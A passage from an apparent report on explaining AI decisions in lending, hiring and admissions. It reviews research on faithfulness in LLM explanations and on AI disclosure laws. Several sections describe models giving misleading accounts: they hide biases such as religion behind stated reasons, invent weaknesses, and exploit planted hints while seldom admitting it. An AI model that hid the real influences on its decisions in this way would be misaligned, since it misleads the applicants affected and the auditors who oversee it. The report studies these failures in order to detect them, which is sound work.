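Few refused applicants could make sense of a table of SHAP values. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn such tables into written explanations for 400 people with unfavourable results. The cases came from four datasets, on credit, employment, school results and law-school admission. Each prompt contained the person's data, typical values for people the scoring model accepted, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. A sixth language model extracted each explanation's claims about those inputs, and software compared the claims with the table.

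| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Most of the direction errors (86%) presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. In the credit data, for instance, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, which few people would expect. GPT-4o mini got this wrong every time, so an applicant who believed its letter would try to fix something that had helped them.

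The errors are not random slips. For *How good is my story?* (2024), Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens deliberately reversed the signs in SHAP tables before giving them to four language models, so that scoring five goals, say, appeared to hurt a football team's chance of an award. Between 15% and 31% of the directions in the resulting prose matched the original table, when ordinary copying errors would have produced about 4%. The models had replaced implausible entries with plausible ones. This is a serious fault in an explanation, because a scoring model's strangest habits are the ones an auditor most needs to hear about. (People make mistakes at this task too. The researchers wrote 60 explanations themselves, and seven contained an error or an ambiguity.)

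Language models also add causal explanations, which SHAP values do not provide. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked models to suggest briefly why each input mattered. One response attributed the effect of fouls to a general dislike of aggressive play. That may be true of football, but nothing in the table supports it. The researchers hoped to catch unreasonable suggestions by using another language model to measure how improbable the text was. This worked on most sentences they had altered by hand, but it did not reliably identify text based on reversed tables, probably because the models that wrote it had made it sound sensible.

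In a third of the school cases, all three top inputs counted in the student's favour, so nothing in the list explained the bad result. The two Mistral models then often invented a weakness, writing to students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The prompt had asked them to explain an unfavourable decision. A lender could reduce this risk by first checking that the listed inputs counted against the applicant.

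Such errors can affect some groups more than others even when the language model ignores group membership. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini usually treated one to five years' work experience as a drawback, although it had counted in the employee's favour. Twice as many women as men had that much experience, so the model's explanations correctly described whether the most important input had helped or hurt for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding sex and age from the model doesn't fix this. Hiding protected characteristics did help with another problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included an assurance that race and gender had played no part in its letters to 38% of non-white law-school applicants, but only 12% of white ones. The letters were limited to 250 words, so the assurance left less room for the applicant's own record. Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant group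 differences when they used either of the two most accurate models and withheld protected characteristics, though with 100 people per dataset they could have missed small ones.

A lender can catch many of these errors before sending the letter. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tested a method in which ordinary code compares each explanation with the SHAP table and returns a list of errors for the language model to correct. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of explanations containing an error fell from 30 in 100 to 3 in 100 within three rounds. Adding another model to improve the flow made the ranking less accurate on four of the five datasets. The check only compares the explanation with the SHAP table, so a letter with a perfect score still has all the table's problems with baselines and correlated inputs.

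### More confidence without more accuracy

Fluent prose may make readers more confident without making them better informed. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using forecasts of a household's electricity use. Judges estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. With the input data, SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, they were right 41.7% of the time. With a written explanation added, they were right 39.2% of the time, a difference well within chance. Average confidence rose from 3.3 with only the forecast and inputs to 3.9 with everything, but most of that rise came from the SHAP values and error statistics, before the explanation was added.

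Two further experiments concern the prose more directly. Text with no useful content also raised confidence, and real explanations made the judges less likely to notice when a forecast was based on abnormal inputs. All the judges were language models, so the results only suggest how people might respond. They apply more directly to a company that uses one language model to review another's decisions.

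### A true reason that doesn't help

A language model may stop at the first reason it finds for a decision, even when it can read the written rules behind it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States with assets above the limit and a suitable home of their own. Either fact disqualifies them. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, correctly explained that their assets were too high but did not mention the home. A family that acted on this explanation and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

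When an application is refused for several reasons, telling the applicant only one is enough if fixing it also removes the others. This depends on the rules, so an agency can check it before using a model to write explanations. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar V examined, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of refusals with several reasons. Twenty language models then wrote explanations of such refusals. The frontier models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, named enough facts to make approval possible in 92% to 99% of cases. Small open models did much worse, with the lowest at 23%. Even the higher figures are generous, because an explanation passed if some change to the facts it named would lead to approval, whether or not it stated that change.

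The usual quality check is to ask a language model whether the reasons are correct. This missed the problem, because the model approved nearly every explanation. A strong model caught most of the failures when asked whether acting on the reasons would work. Prompting the model for every applicable rule also helped. Rule systems of this kind can compute all the reasons exactly, so Arunkumar V recommends building the explanation from the rules themselves.

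### Changing one sentence in a loan file

When a language model makes the decision itself, an auditor can test its stated reasons by changing one input in the file, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions that input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out the four possible results. An explanation is faithful if it mentions an input that changed the decision or omits one that didn't. It is unfaithful if it omits an input that changed the decision, which may hide discrimination, or cites one that didn't, which may lead an applicant to fix the wrong thing.

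*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer. The model received two copies of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other. In explaining the rejection, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern. In explaining the approval, it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason, so a supervisor who read only one of them would have found nothing wrong with it.

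One pair of applications is weak evidence, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it approves a borderline application half the time, two identical copies will get different decisions half the time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore warns against treating single runs as definitive. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2,500 applications for the same reason. Chance reversals should favour each version about equally, but the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 loans. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million tries. Only about 12% of the responses in the reversed cases cited religion as a reason.

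The researchers tested seven models on loans, hiring and university admissions, and found influences of this kind in all seven. In lending, five models favoured women by roughly 1.5 to 3 percentage points, and two versions of Google's Gemma approved formally written applications 3 to 4 points more often. Some of these effects could come from flaws in the altered files, although the researchers discarded 42% of the changes they considered because those changes affected more than the intended detail. To check the method, they gave a model 40 secret biases, and the test found 34.

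The test counts a factor as mentioned even if the model dismisses it, as Grok 4.1 Fast did when it described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model could therefore pass the test while denying that a factor influenced its decision when it did. For a loan applicant, that is at least as bad as the model not mentioning the factor.

### From single influences to a score

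Turpin and colleagues had already observed the same behaviour in 2023. They added irrelevant cues to prompts, such as example questions whose correct answers followed a pattern in their position, or a claim that an expert favoured one answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure that covers all the facts in a question at once, and illustrates the problem with two applicants for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74% of runs. When the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never sex.

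For each fact $C$ in a question $x$, Matton and colleagues calculate its actual effect on the answers:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{c' \in V} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

$V$ is the set of alternative values for the fact, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the real value $c$ replaced by $c'$. $P(Y \mid x)$ is the probability of each answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The faithfulness score is the correlation between how much each fact affects the answers and how often the explanations cite it as an influence. It is high if the explanations mostly cite the facts that mattered, and low or negative if they mostly cite others.

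Knowing how a model's explanations mislead is often more useful than knowing their overall score. On questions designed to reveal social bias, explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of people's identities and of safety measures. On medical questions, their explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answers. A hospital that knows this can keep using a model's answers and disregard its account of which evidence it used.

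Comparing stated reasons with SHAP values is a less convincing test. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) compared the two for three small open models judging LendingClub loans, and found that they often did not match. But part of the comparison involved asking each model whether a factor such as income would generally help an application, which is a question more about lending than about the model's own decision. The SHAP values were also rough estimates, even though each loan took about 440 runs of the model.

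### Do reasoning models admit to using a hint?

Newer models write a long chain of reasoning before their answer, which gives them more room to mention what influenced them. In 2025 Anthropic tested two such models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Anthropic also trained models in settings where following a hint earned a reward. These models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

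Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints changed the answer to the wrong one in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The table gives results for six of the models. The first column of figures comes from Claude Sonnet 4's judgments, and the other two come from a cruder keyword search.

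| Model | Reasoning acknowledges hint | Keyword in reasoning | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed between the studies. Judging the same answers differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models within a study, but they do not show how honest a model is in general.

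Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged 79% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 54% of those attributed to a Stanford professor, and 36% of those stating that the model had given the same answer before. In a loan file, a broker's note recommending approval or a record of an earlier decision would resemble the hints that models acknowledged least often.

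The last column is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the finished explanation. Across all 12 models, keywords related to the hint appeared in about 88% of the reasoning and 29% of the final answers. An applicant or loan officer who sees only the final answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements. This may not be concealment, since short answers leave things out. A lender using such a model should keep the reasoning if the supplier provides it.

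### The case for self-explanations

Critics object that these tests look only for failures. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that capable models will increasingly ignore planted hints, leaving hint tests with less to measure. In Young's study, hints still changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

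They showed a second language model a question and the first model's answer, and asked it to predict the first model's answer to a similar question. The second model made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and the score is the share of the possible gain in accuracy that an explanation achieves. An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% gains 6 of a possible 20 points, so it scores 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions about realistic cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two characteristics. A model's own explanations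 helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information that an outsider could not work out from the answer.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men, explaining that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that going straight would kill four women, the model chose to swerve into the men.

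An explanation can help people predict most of a model's decisions and still omit a bias. Suppose a lending model's explanation correctly describes how it uses income and debt but omits religion, which changes 4% of its decisions. An observer who relied on the explanation would still predict the other 96% correctly, so the explanation would score highly for predictive value. That score is useful to a loan officer who wants to understand how the model usually works, but a lender that needs to rule out an unlawful influence has to test for it directly.

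### Training models to describe themselves

Training can also make self-explanations more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to give particular weights to different factors when making choices, such as the features of a product, and then asked the models to report those weights. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised it to about 0.75 for both.

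Part of the improvement seems to come from the model's access to its own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models trained to explain them. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on a fixed set of explanations based on an earlier version's behaviour. The resulting explanations often matched the current model better than the earlier one, and they continued to match its behaviour after further training changed it. This would help developers who update a model often and cannot write new training examples every time.

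These results give developers a good reason to train models for faithfulness, since it can evidently change. But developers can only reward accurate reports about influences they have measured. A model trained on hundreds of changes to income and employment may still omit religion from its stated reasons when religion affected its decision, and a deployer would not find out without testing for that.

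### What a fixed form can check

Many deployers have the language model fill in a template with fields for the decision, the main reasons, whether each counted for or against the applicant, and the part of the file it came from. Because every explanation then has the same structure, ordinary code can check thousands of them. It can reject a reason that is not on the approved list, a figure that differs from the application, or a high income listed as a reason for refusal.

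Checking a model's explanations for errors can help identify wrong classifications. *Exploring the Reliability of Self-explanation and its Relationship with Classification* (2025) found that small models doing financial classification contradicted themselves more often than they misstated facts, for example by citing a negative attribute as a reason for a positive result. Both kinds of error were associated with wrong classifications, and factual errors were the better warning sign. A deployer can therefore have a person review an application when the model's explanation fails a check, even if nobody knows why the model made the mistake.

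None of these checks can show that the listed reasons produced the decision. Both explanations of the altered loan file could have passed them, because the debt-to-income ratio was real, relevant and correctly copied. A template that requires four reasons can even create false ones if only two mattered.

The order of the fields also matters, because reasons can influence the decision only if the model writes them first. But asking for them first may change the decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out, so a lender should test the model with the same template it will use for real applications.

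### Evidence that doesn't rely on the model's account

An auditor has several other sources of evidence, and each answers a different question.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which model version, prompt and documents produced the output | Which parts of the input mattered |
| Retrieved passages | Which policy or record the model was given, and whether it quoted it correctly | Whether the passage affected the decision |
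| Rules in ordinary code | Exactly which rule refused the applicant | Whether the facts given to the rules were right |
| Reruns with changed inputs | Whether a particular change alters the decision | The effect of anything nobody thought to change |

Every other check depends on logs, because an auditor cannot repeat a decision without the original prompt and model version. Readers can easily mistake retrieved passages, which a system looks up and adds to the prompt, for the reasons behind a decision. A model may cite the lender's policy on self-employed applicants even when it decided on other grounds. To test this, the auditor can delete the passage and run the application again many times. If the decision stays the same, the passage probably did not affect it.

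Of these methods, only reruns directly test a language model's reasons, and the number needed depends on the question. A few dozen runs of each version of an application may show that a higher income would usually get that applicant approved. Detecting a bias of three or four percentage points takes thousands of applications. A small lender may not have that many, but it could use invented ones, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

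Rules in code give the strongest evidence of why a decision was made, and a lender can often use them alongside a language model. The model can read payslips and bank statements and enter the applicant's income and debts in a form. Ordinary code then applies the lending criteria and produces the reasons for a refusal. The applicant can check the extracted figures against their documents. This doesn't work for judgements that nobody can write down as rules, such as whether a business plan is realistic. For those, the lender can have an underwriter make the decision and record the reasons, or use the model's judgement and keep testing it with altered applications.

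## Notices and labels shown to users

Few people affected by an AI system will read its model card. They are more likely to see a notice or label, often only a sentence or two long. How useful it is depends a good deal on when it appears, because the timing determines what the reader can still do.

| When it appears | What it states | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | An automated tool will play a part in a decision about you | Ask questions, apply elsewhere, or opt out where the law allows it |
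| During use | You are talking to an AI | Ask for a person, or share less |
| On content | AI made or altered this picture, recording or text | Check it before believing or sharing it |
| After a bad outcome | What the organisation decided, what part the tool played and what rights you have | Correct the data, ask for a review or complain |

### Two notices for one loan

The two specimens below are invented and roughly follow a Colorado law that starts on January 1, 2027. A lender could show the first beside the "apply" button on its website:

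> We use automated software to help decide whether to offer you a loan and on what terms. You can read more about the software and the information it uses at [link].

The second is for the applicant in the earlier scorecard example, who scored 45 points against a pass mark of 90:

> We have refused your application for a $10,000 personal loan. Automated software gave your application a score of 45. We refuse every application that scores below 90, and no employee reviewed yours. Your score is low mainly because you are using most of your credit card limits and your accounts are new. The software used your application form and your credit report from [agency]. At [link] you can find the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. You can also request your data, correct mistakes in it, and ask for a review by a person who can change the decision.

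The first notice would stay accurate through years of changes to the model because it contains almost nothing that could become false. For the same reason, it gives people little help in deciding whether to apply. Several claims in the second notice could be wrong. The lender's logs can confirm the score, the version and the absence of a reviewer, but only tests of the model can confirm the two reasons.

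### Colorado's short notice and long letter

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced a 2024 AI act that never took effect. The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies to a tool if its output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

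Before using the tool, the deployer must give clear notice of its use and explain how to learn more. A prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough. The deployer must give a fuller account within 30 days of an adverse outcome. This account must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, explain the person's rights, and give a simple way to request the tool's name, version and developer and the types and sources of data used. A loan approval can count as an adverse outcome if its terms are so much worse than other people's that they effectively put the loan out of reach.

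The person can then correct factual errors in the data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, an applicant whose credit report shows a card balance they have paid off can have the balance corrected, but must ask for a review to get a new decision. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. However, the deployer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a standard that could be disputed for small loans.

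Federal law already requires lenders to send adverse action notices, so they need no second letter if the federal notice also satisfies Colorado's requirements. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published on August 11, seems more lenient than the act on this point. It would accept a federal notice with added information about the tool and the applicant's rights, but does not list a description of the tool's role among the additions. A refused borrower might therefore learn that the lender used software but not whether the software decided alone.

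The exception also applies only when the lender sends a federal notice. In one of the draft's examples, a bank refers an overdue card debt to collectors because software inferred that the customer was unlikely to repay. The bank sends no federal notice for this decision, so it owes the customer the full Colorado letter.

### California's longer notice and right of access

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's privacy law, also start to apply to businesses on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two sets of rules.

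| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data | Organisations of any size, including non-profits |
| Which tools | Those that make a significant decision without human involvement | Those that materially influence a consequential decision |
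| Before use | The data that affect the output, the type of output, its role and the human's role, the alternative process, and the person's rights | That a tool is in use, and how to learn more |
| Afterwards | On request, the tool's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output and how the business used that output | After an adverse outcome, the decision, the tool's role and the person's rights |
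| Ways to object | An opt-out or an appeal to a human, with exceptions | Correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

A lender whose underwriters make the final decision could fall under Colorado's act but outside California's rules. California counts a review as human involvement only if the reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An applicant cannot check whether the underwriter did any of this or just clicked "confirm".

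California's access right gives people a more detailed explanation than Colorado's letter, since it covers how the tool turned their data into an output. But people get that explanation only if they ask, whereas Colorado requires deployers to write to everyone who suffers an adverse outcome. California's opt-out also depends on people reading a notice before anything has gone wrong.

California's rules have a larger gap for borrowers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) points out that Colorado's act applies to data sets that California exempts. California's privacy law excludes personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on customer data at financial institutions. The state's rules therefore don't apply to much of the data in an ordinary consumer loan application, even though they name lending as a covered field.

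### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1. The office revised its August draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries objected that the rules allow too little time to comply and may conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

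One of the main disputes is over which tools the rules should cover. In its August draft, the state asked the public to help choose between two tests, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. Under the October version, the state would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the tool's output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently.

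That is true, but once an underwriter has seen a score, an outsider cannot tell whether it swayed them, and the underwriter may not know either. Only the lender can keep evidence, so it is reasonable to make the lender produce it. The draft lets deployers rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently considered substantial information.

Crenshaw also wants the state to exclude tools that only apply preset cut-offs, arguing that they exercise no discretion. This would exempt some of the decisions that are easiest to explain. An automatic refusal like the one under the green-card rule at Earnest, the student lender in the Massachusetts case, would not require a Colorado letter. The August draft, by contrast, specifically requires deployers to disclose any factor that led to automatic denial.

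There are also arguments about how much detail a letter needs:

- **Sources.** Both drafts would make deployers identify their data sources by name, including the sources behind a data broker. Crenshaw calls this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and proposes categories such as "public records". But someone with an error in their file needs to know whose file it is.
- **Scores.** The October draft would let people obtain the score or ranking that a tool gave them. Crenshaw warns that scores could help competitors or fraudsters work out how a model behaves. One score reveals very little about a model, though a large collection of scores with matching applications could reveal more. US lenders already disclose the credit scores they obtain from reporting agencies.
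- **Reasons.** The August draft treats "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, explains why this may not help. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" does not know what to investigate. One who learns that the record showed four months of experience against a requirement of twelve can check the record or dispute how the employer applied the requirement.

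The August draft is much stricter about accuracy than about detail. A deployer would break the law if it could not accurately explain the main reasons for a tool's influence on an adverse outcome. Read literally, this would require a lender to know whether its explanation method is faithful, which many may not know.

The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations called the proposed rules a positive step, but argued that deployers could still use them to avoid responsibility. Businesses mainly want more time. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber wants a binding delay of at least twelve months. Until 2030, the act already generally gives a company 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Only the attorney general can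 enforce these duties, so a borrower who never receives a letter cannot sue over it under the act.

### Talking to a chatbot, and labels on what it makes

A second Colorado law, HB 26-1263, also starts on January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, it requires chatbot operators to disclose that users are interacting with AI and not a human, and bars them from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to licensed professional services. The Attorney General's August draft rules would treat a conversation as continuous even if the user pauses or opens a new thread. Such definitions matter when a law requires repeated reminders. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires one at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors.

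From August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. It also requires developers of systems that generate text, pictures, sound or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving developers until February 2, 2027 to add these marks for systems already on the market.

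Deployers have separate duties to disclose deepfakes and to disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The second duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish, without a label, an article drafted entirely by a language model if an editor has checked it. The exception is sensible because the editor can answer for mistakes, but it means readers cannot assume that an unlabelled article was written without AI.

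Partial labelling can also mislead. In a 2020 study of the "implied truth effect", Gordon Pennycook and colleagues attached warnings to some false headlines and found that people then judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. Labelling AI-made pictures might similarly make fakes more credible if their makers removed the labels, although the study did not test this.

### New York's missing notices

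New York City has required notices about hiring software since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human discretion must commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because an employer need not post anything if it doesn't use an automated hiring tool or considers its tool too minor a factor to be covered. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no notice cannot tell either situation from a violation.

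The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, operators misdirected three quarters of them.

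Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because candidates can complain about a missing notice only if they know that the employer used a tool, and they would normally learn that from the notice. Colorado's act has a similar weakness, because a lender that decides its software had no material influence will not send a letter under the act. The presumption that Crenshaw opposes would make that decision harder to defend, which is probably the best argument for the presumption.

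### How accurate are similar labels?

Nobody has yet measured the accuracy of many AI notices, but researchers have tested a similar kind of disclosure, Apple's privacy labels. Since December 2020, Apple has required app developers to fill in their own labels, which list the data each app collects.

In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig, Anastasia Shuba and colleagues examined 1,759 iPhone apps. Of the apps labelled as collecting no data, about 80% contained at least one tracking library, and about 69% contacted a known tracking company's domain when first opened. The second figure is stronger evidence of data collection, because an app can contain code that never runs. A 2023 Mozilla study compared Google's equivalent labels with the privacy policies of 40 popular apps and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. The study doesn't show which document was wrong in each case, and the label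 may sometimes have been accurate.

Some errors in app privacy labels are unintentional. Tianshi Li and colleagues interviewed 12 iPhone developers in 2022 and found that they misread Apple's definitions and had trouble finding out what other companies' code did inside their apps. They sometimes reported too much as well as too little. A small bank that describes a vendor's credit model is in much the same position.

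Privacy labels are also easier to check than AI notices. A researcher with a phone can record an app's network traffic, whereas a refused applicant cannot observe whether an employee read their file. AI notices could therefore be less accurate than privacy labels without anyone outside the company knowing.

### What readers make of notices

Most people don't read notices if they can proceed without doing so. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Users may open a link to an AI disclosure beside an "apply" button no more often.

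People who do notice a disclosure can lose trust in the person who made it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which people learned that someone had used AI for their work. Students' trust fell by about 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, and clients' trust fell by about 20% when a graphic designer disclosed using it. Assurances that a human had checked the work did not remove the effect. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use, so disclosure can still be safer for anyone likely to be caught. The drop in trust may be smaller for lenders, because people expect professors to do their own grading but have long known that banks use software.

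Disclosure can also affect behaviour. In a field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019), a financial services company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%. A short, well-timed notice can therefore matter to people, and a company might prefer to put it somewhere less prominent to avoid losing sales.

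Explanations can reassure people without informing them. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information. With a genuine reason, 94% agreed. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test with an app that recommended meals, and their 30 participants reported similar trust whether the explanation was real or empty.

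Thirty people are too few to show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. In the photocopier study, when the person had 20 pages to copy, 24% of people agreed whether they were given the empty reason or no reason, while 42% agreed when given the genuine one. People may examine a reason more carefully when more is at stake, as with a refused loan rather than a suggested lunch. Even so, a lender should not take a lack of complaints about its letters as evidence that the reasons in them are good.

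People who read a notice carefully may still misunderstand it. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Readers seem to have assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision, which the label did not rule out. Shikun Zhang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users about Apple's privacy labels and found that unfamiliar terms and a confusing layout made the labels harder to understand. The phrase "automated software helped us decide" is also unclear, since it could describe a spell-checker or a model that made the whole decision. Colorado's draft addresses this by asking deployers to specify the software's role, for example that its score counted equally with the interviewers'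 scores.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure rarely works and that lawmakers should mostly abandon it. For a notice to help, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to supply it accurately, and people have to read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. If any of these steps fails, so does the notice. Each notice also competes with all the others a person receives, so even one that seems reasonable on its own adds to more text than anyone could read. Lawmakers keep requiring more notices because disclosure costs little and offends few people, and they may then feel less need to regulate the harmful practice itself.

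The evidence that simplifying notices helps is weak. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested simplified privacy notices on people who were about to answer intimate questions online. The simpler versions had little or no effect on how well people understood the policy or how much they revealed.

Defenders of disclosure reply that notices are useful even if ordinary customers don't read them. Peter Swire, who worked on privacy policy in the Clinton administration, argued in 2002 that the much-mocked privacy notices from American banks had forced the banks to find out what they did with customers' data. Regulators and lawyers can also hold a company to account if a published statement turns out to be false. Journalists can use notices too. Soon after Apple introduced its labels, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* tested apps labelled as collecting no data and reported that many of the labels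 were false.

The reply is persuasive only for notices that experts can find and that contain something to check. The New York investigators were the kind of reader it relies on, and they found no notice at most of the 391 employers. Colorado's notice before use will be public but may contain only a sentence. The detailed letters will go to individuals, so journalists and researchers will see them only if the recipients share them. Lawmakers who want notices to serve experts would have to make more of the detail public, preferably in one register that software can search.

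Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is weaker against letters sent after a refusal. The reader has just lost something, the information is about them, and they have a specific next step. The number of refused applicants who corrected their data or won a new decision would be good evidence of how well the letters work. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on the chances given to companies to fix violations, but the act does not require the report to include data corrections or reviews of decisions.

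## How the documents are versioned, approved and kept current

From January 2027, a borrower who is refused a loan in Colorado can ask which version of the software scored them. The answer is useful only if the lender can still find the documents for that version and they describe what the software did on the day of the decision.

### From model file to published document

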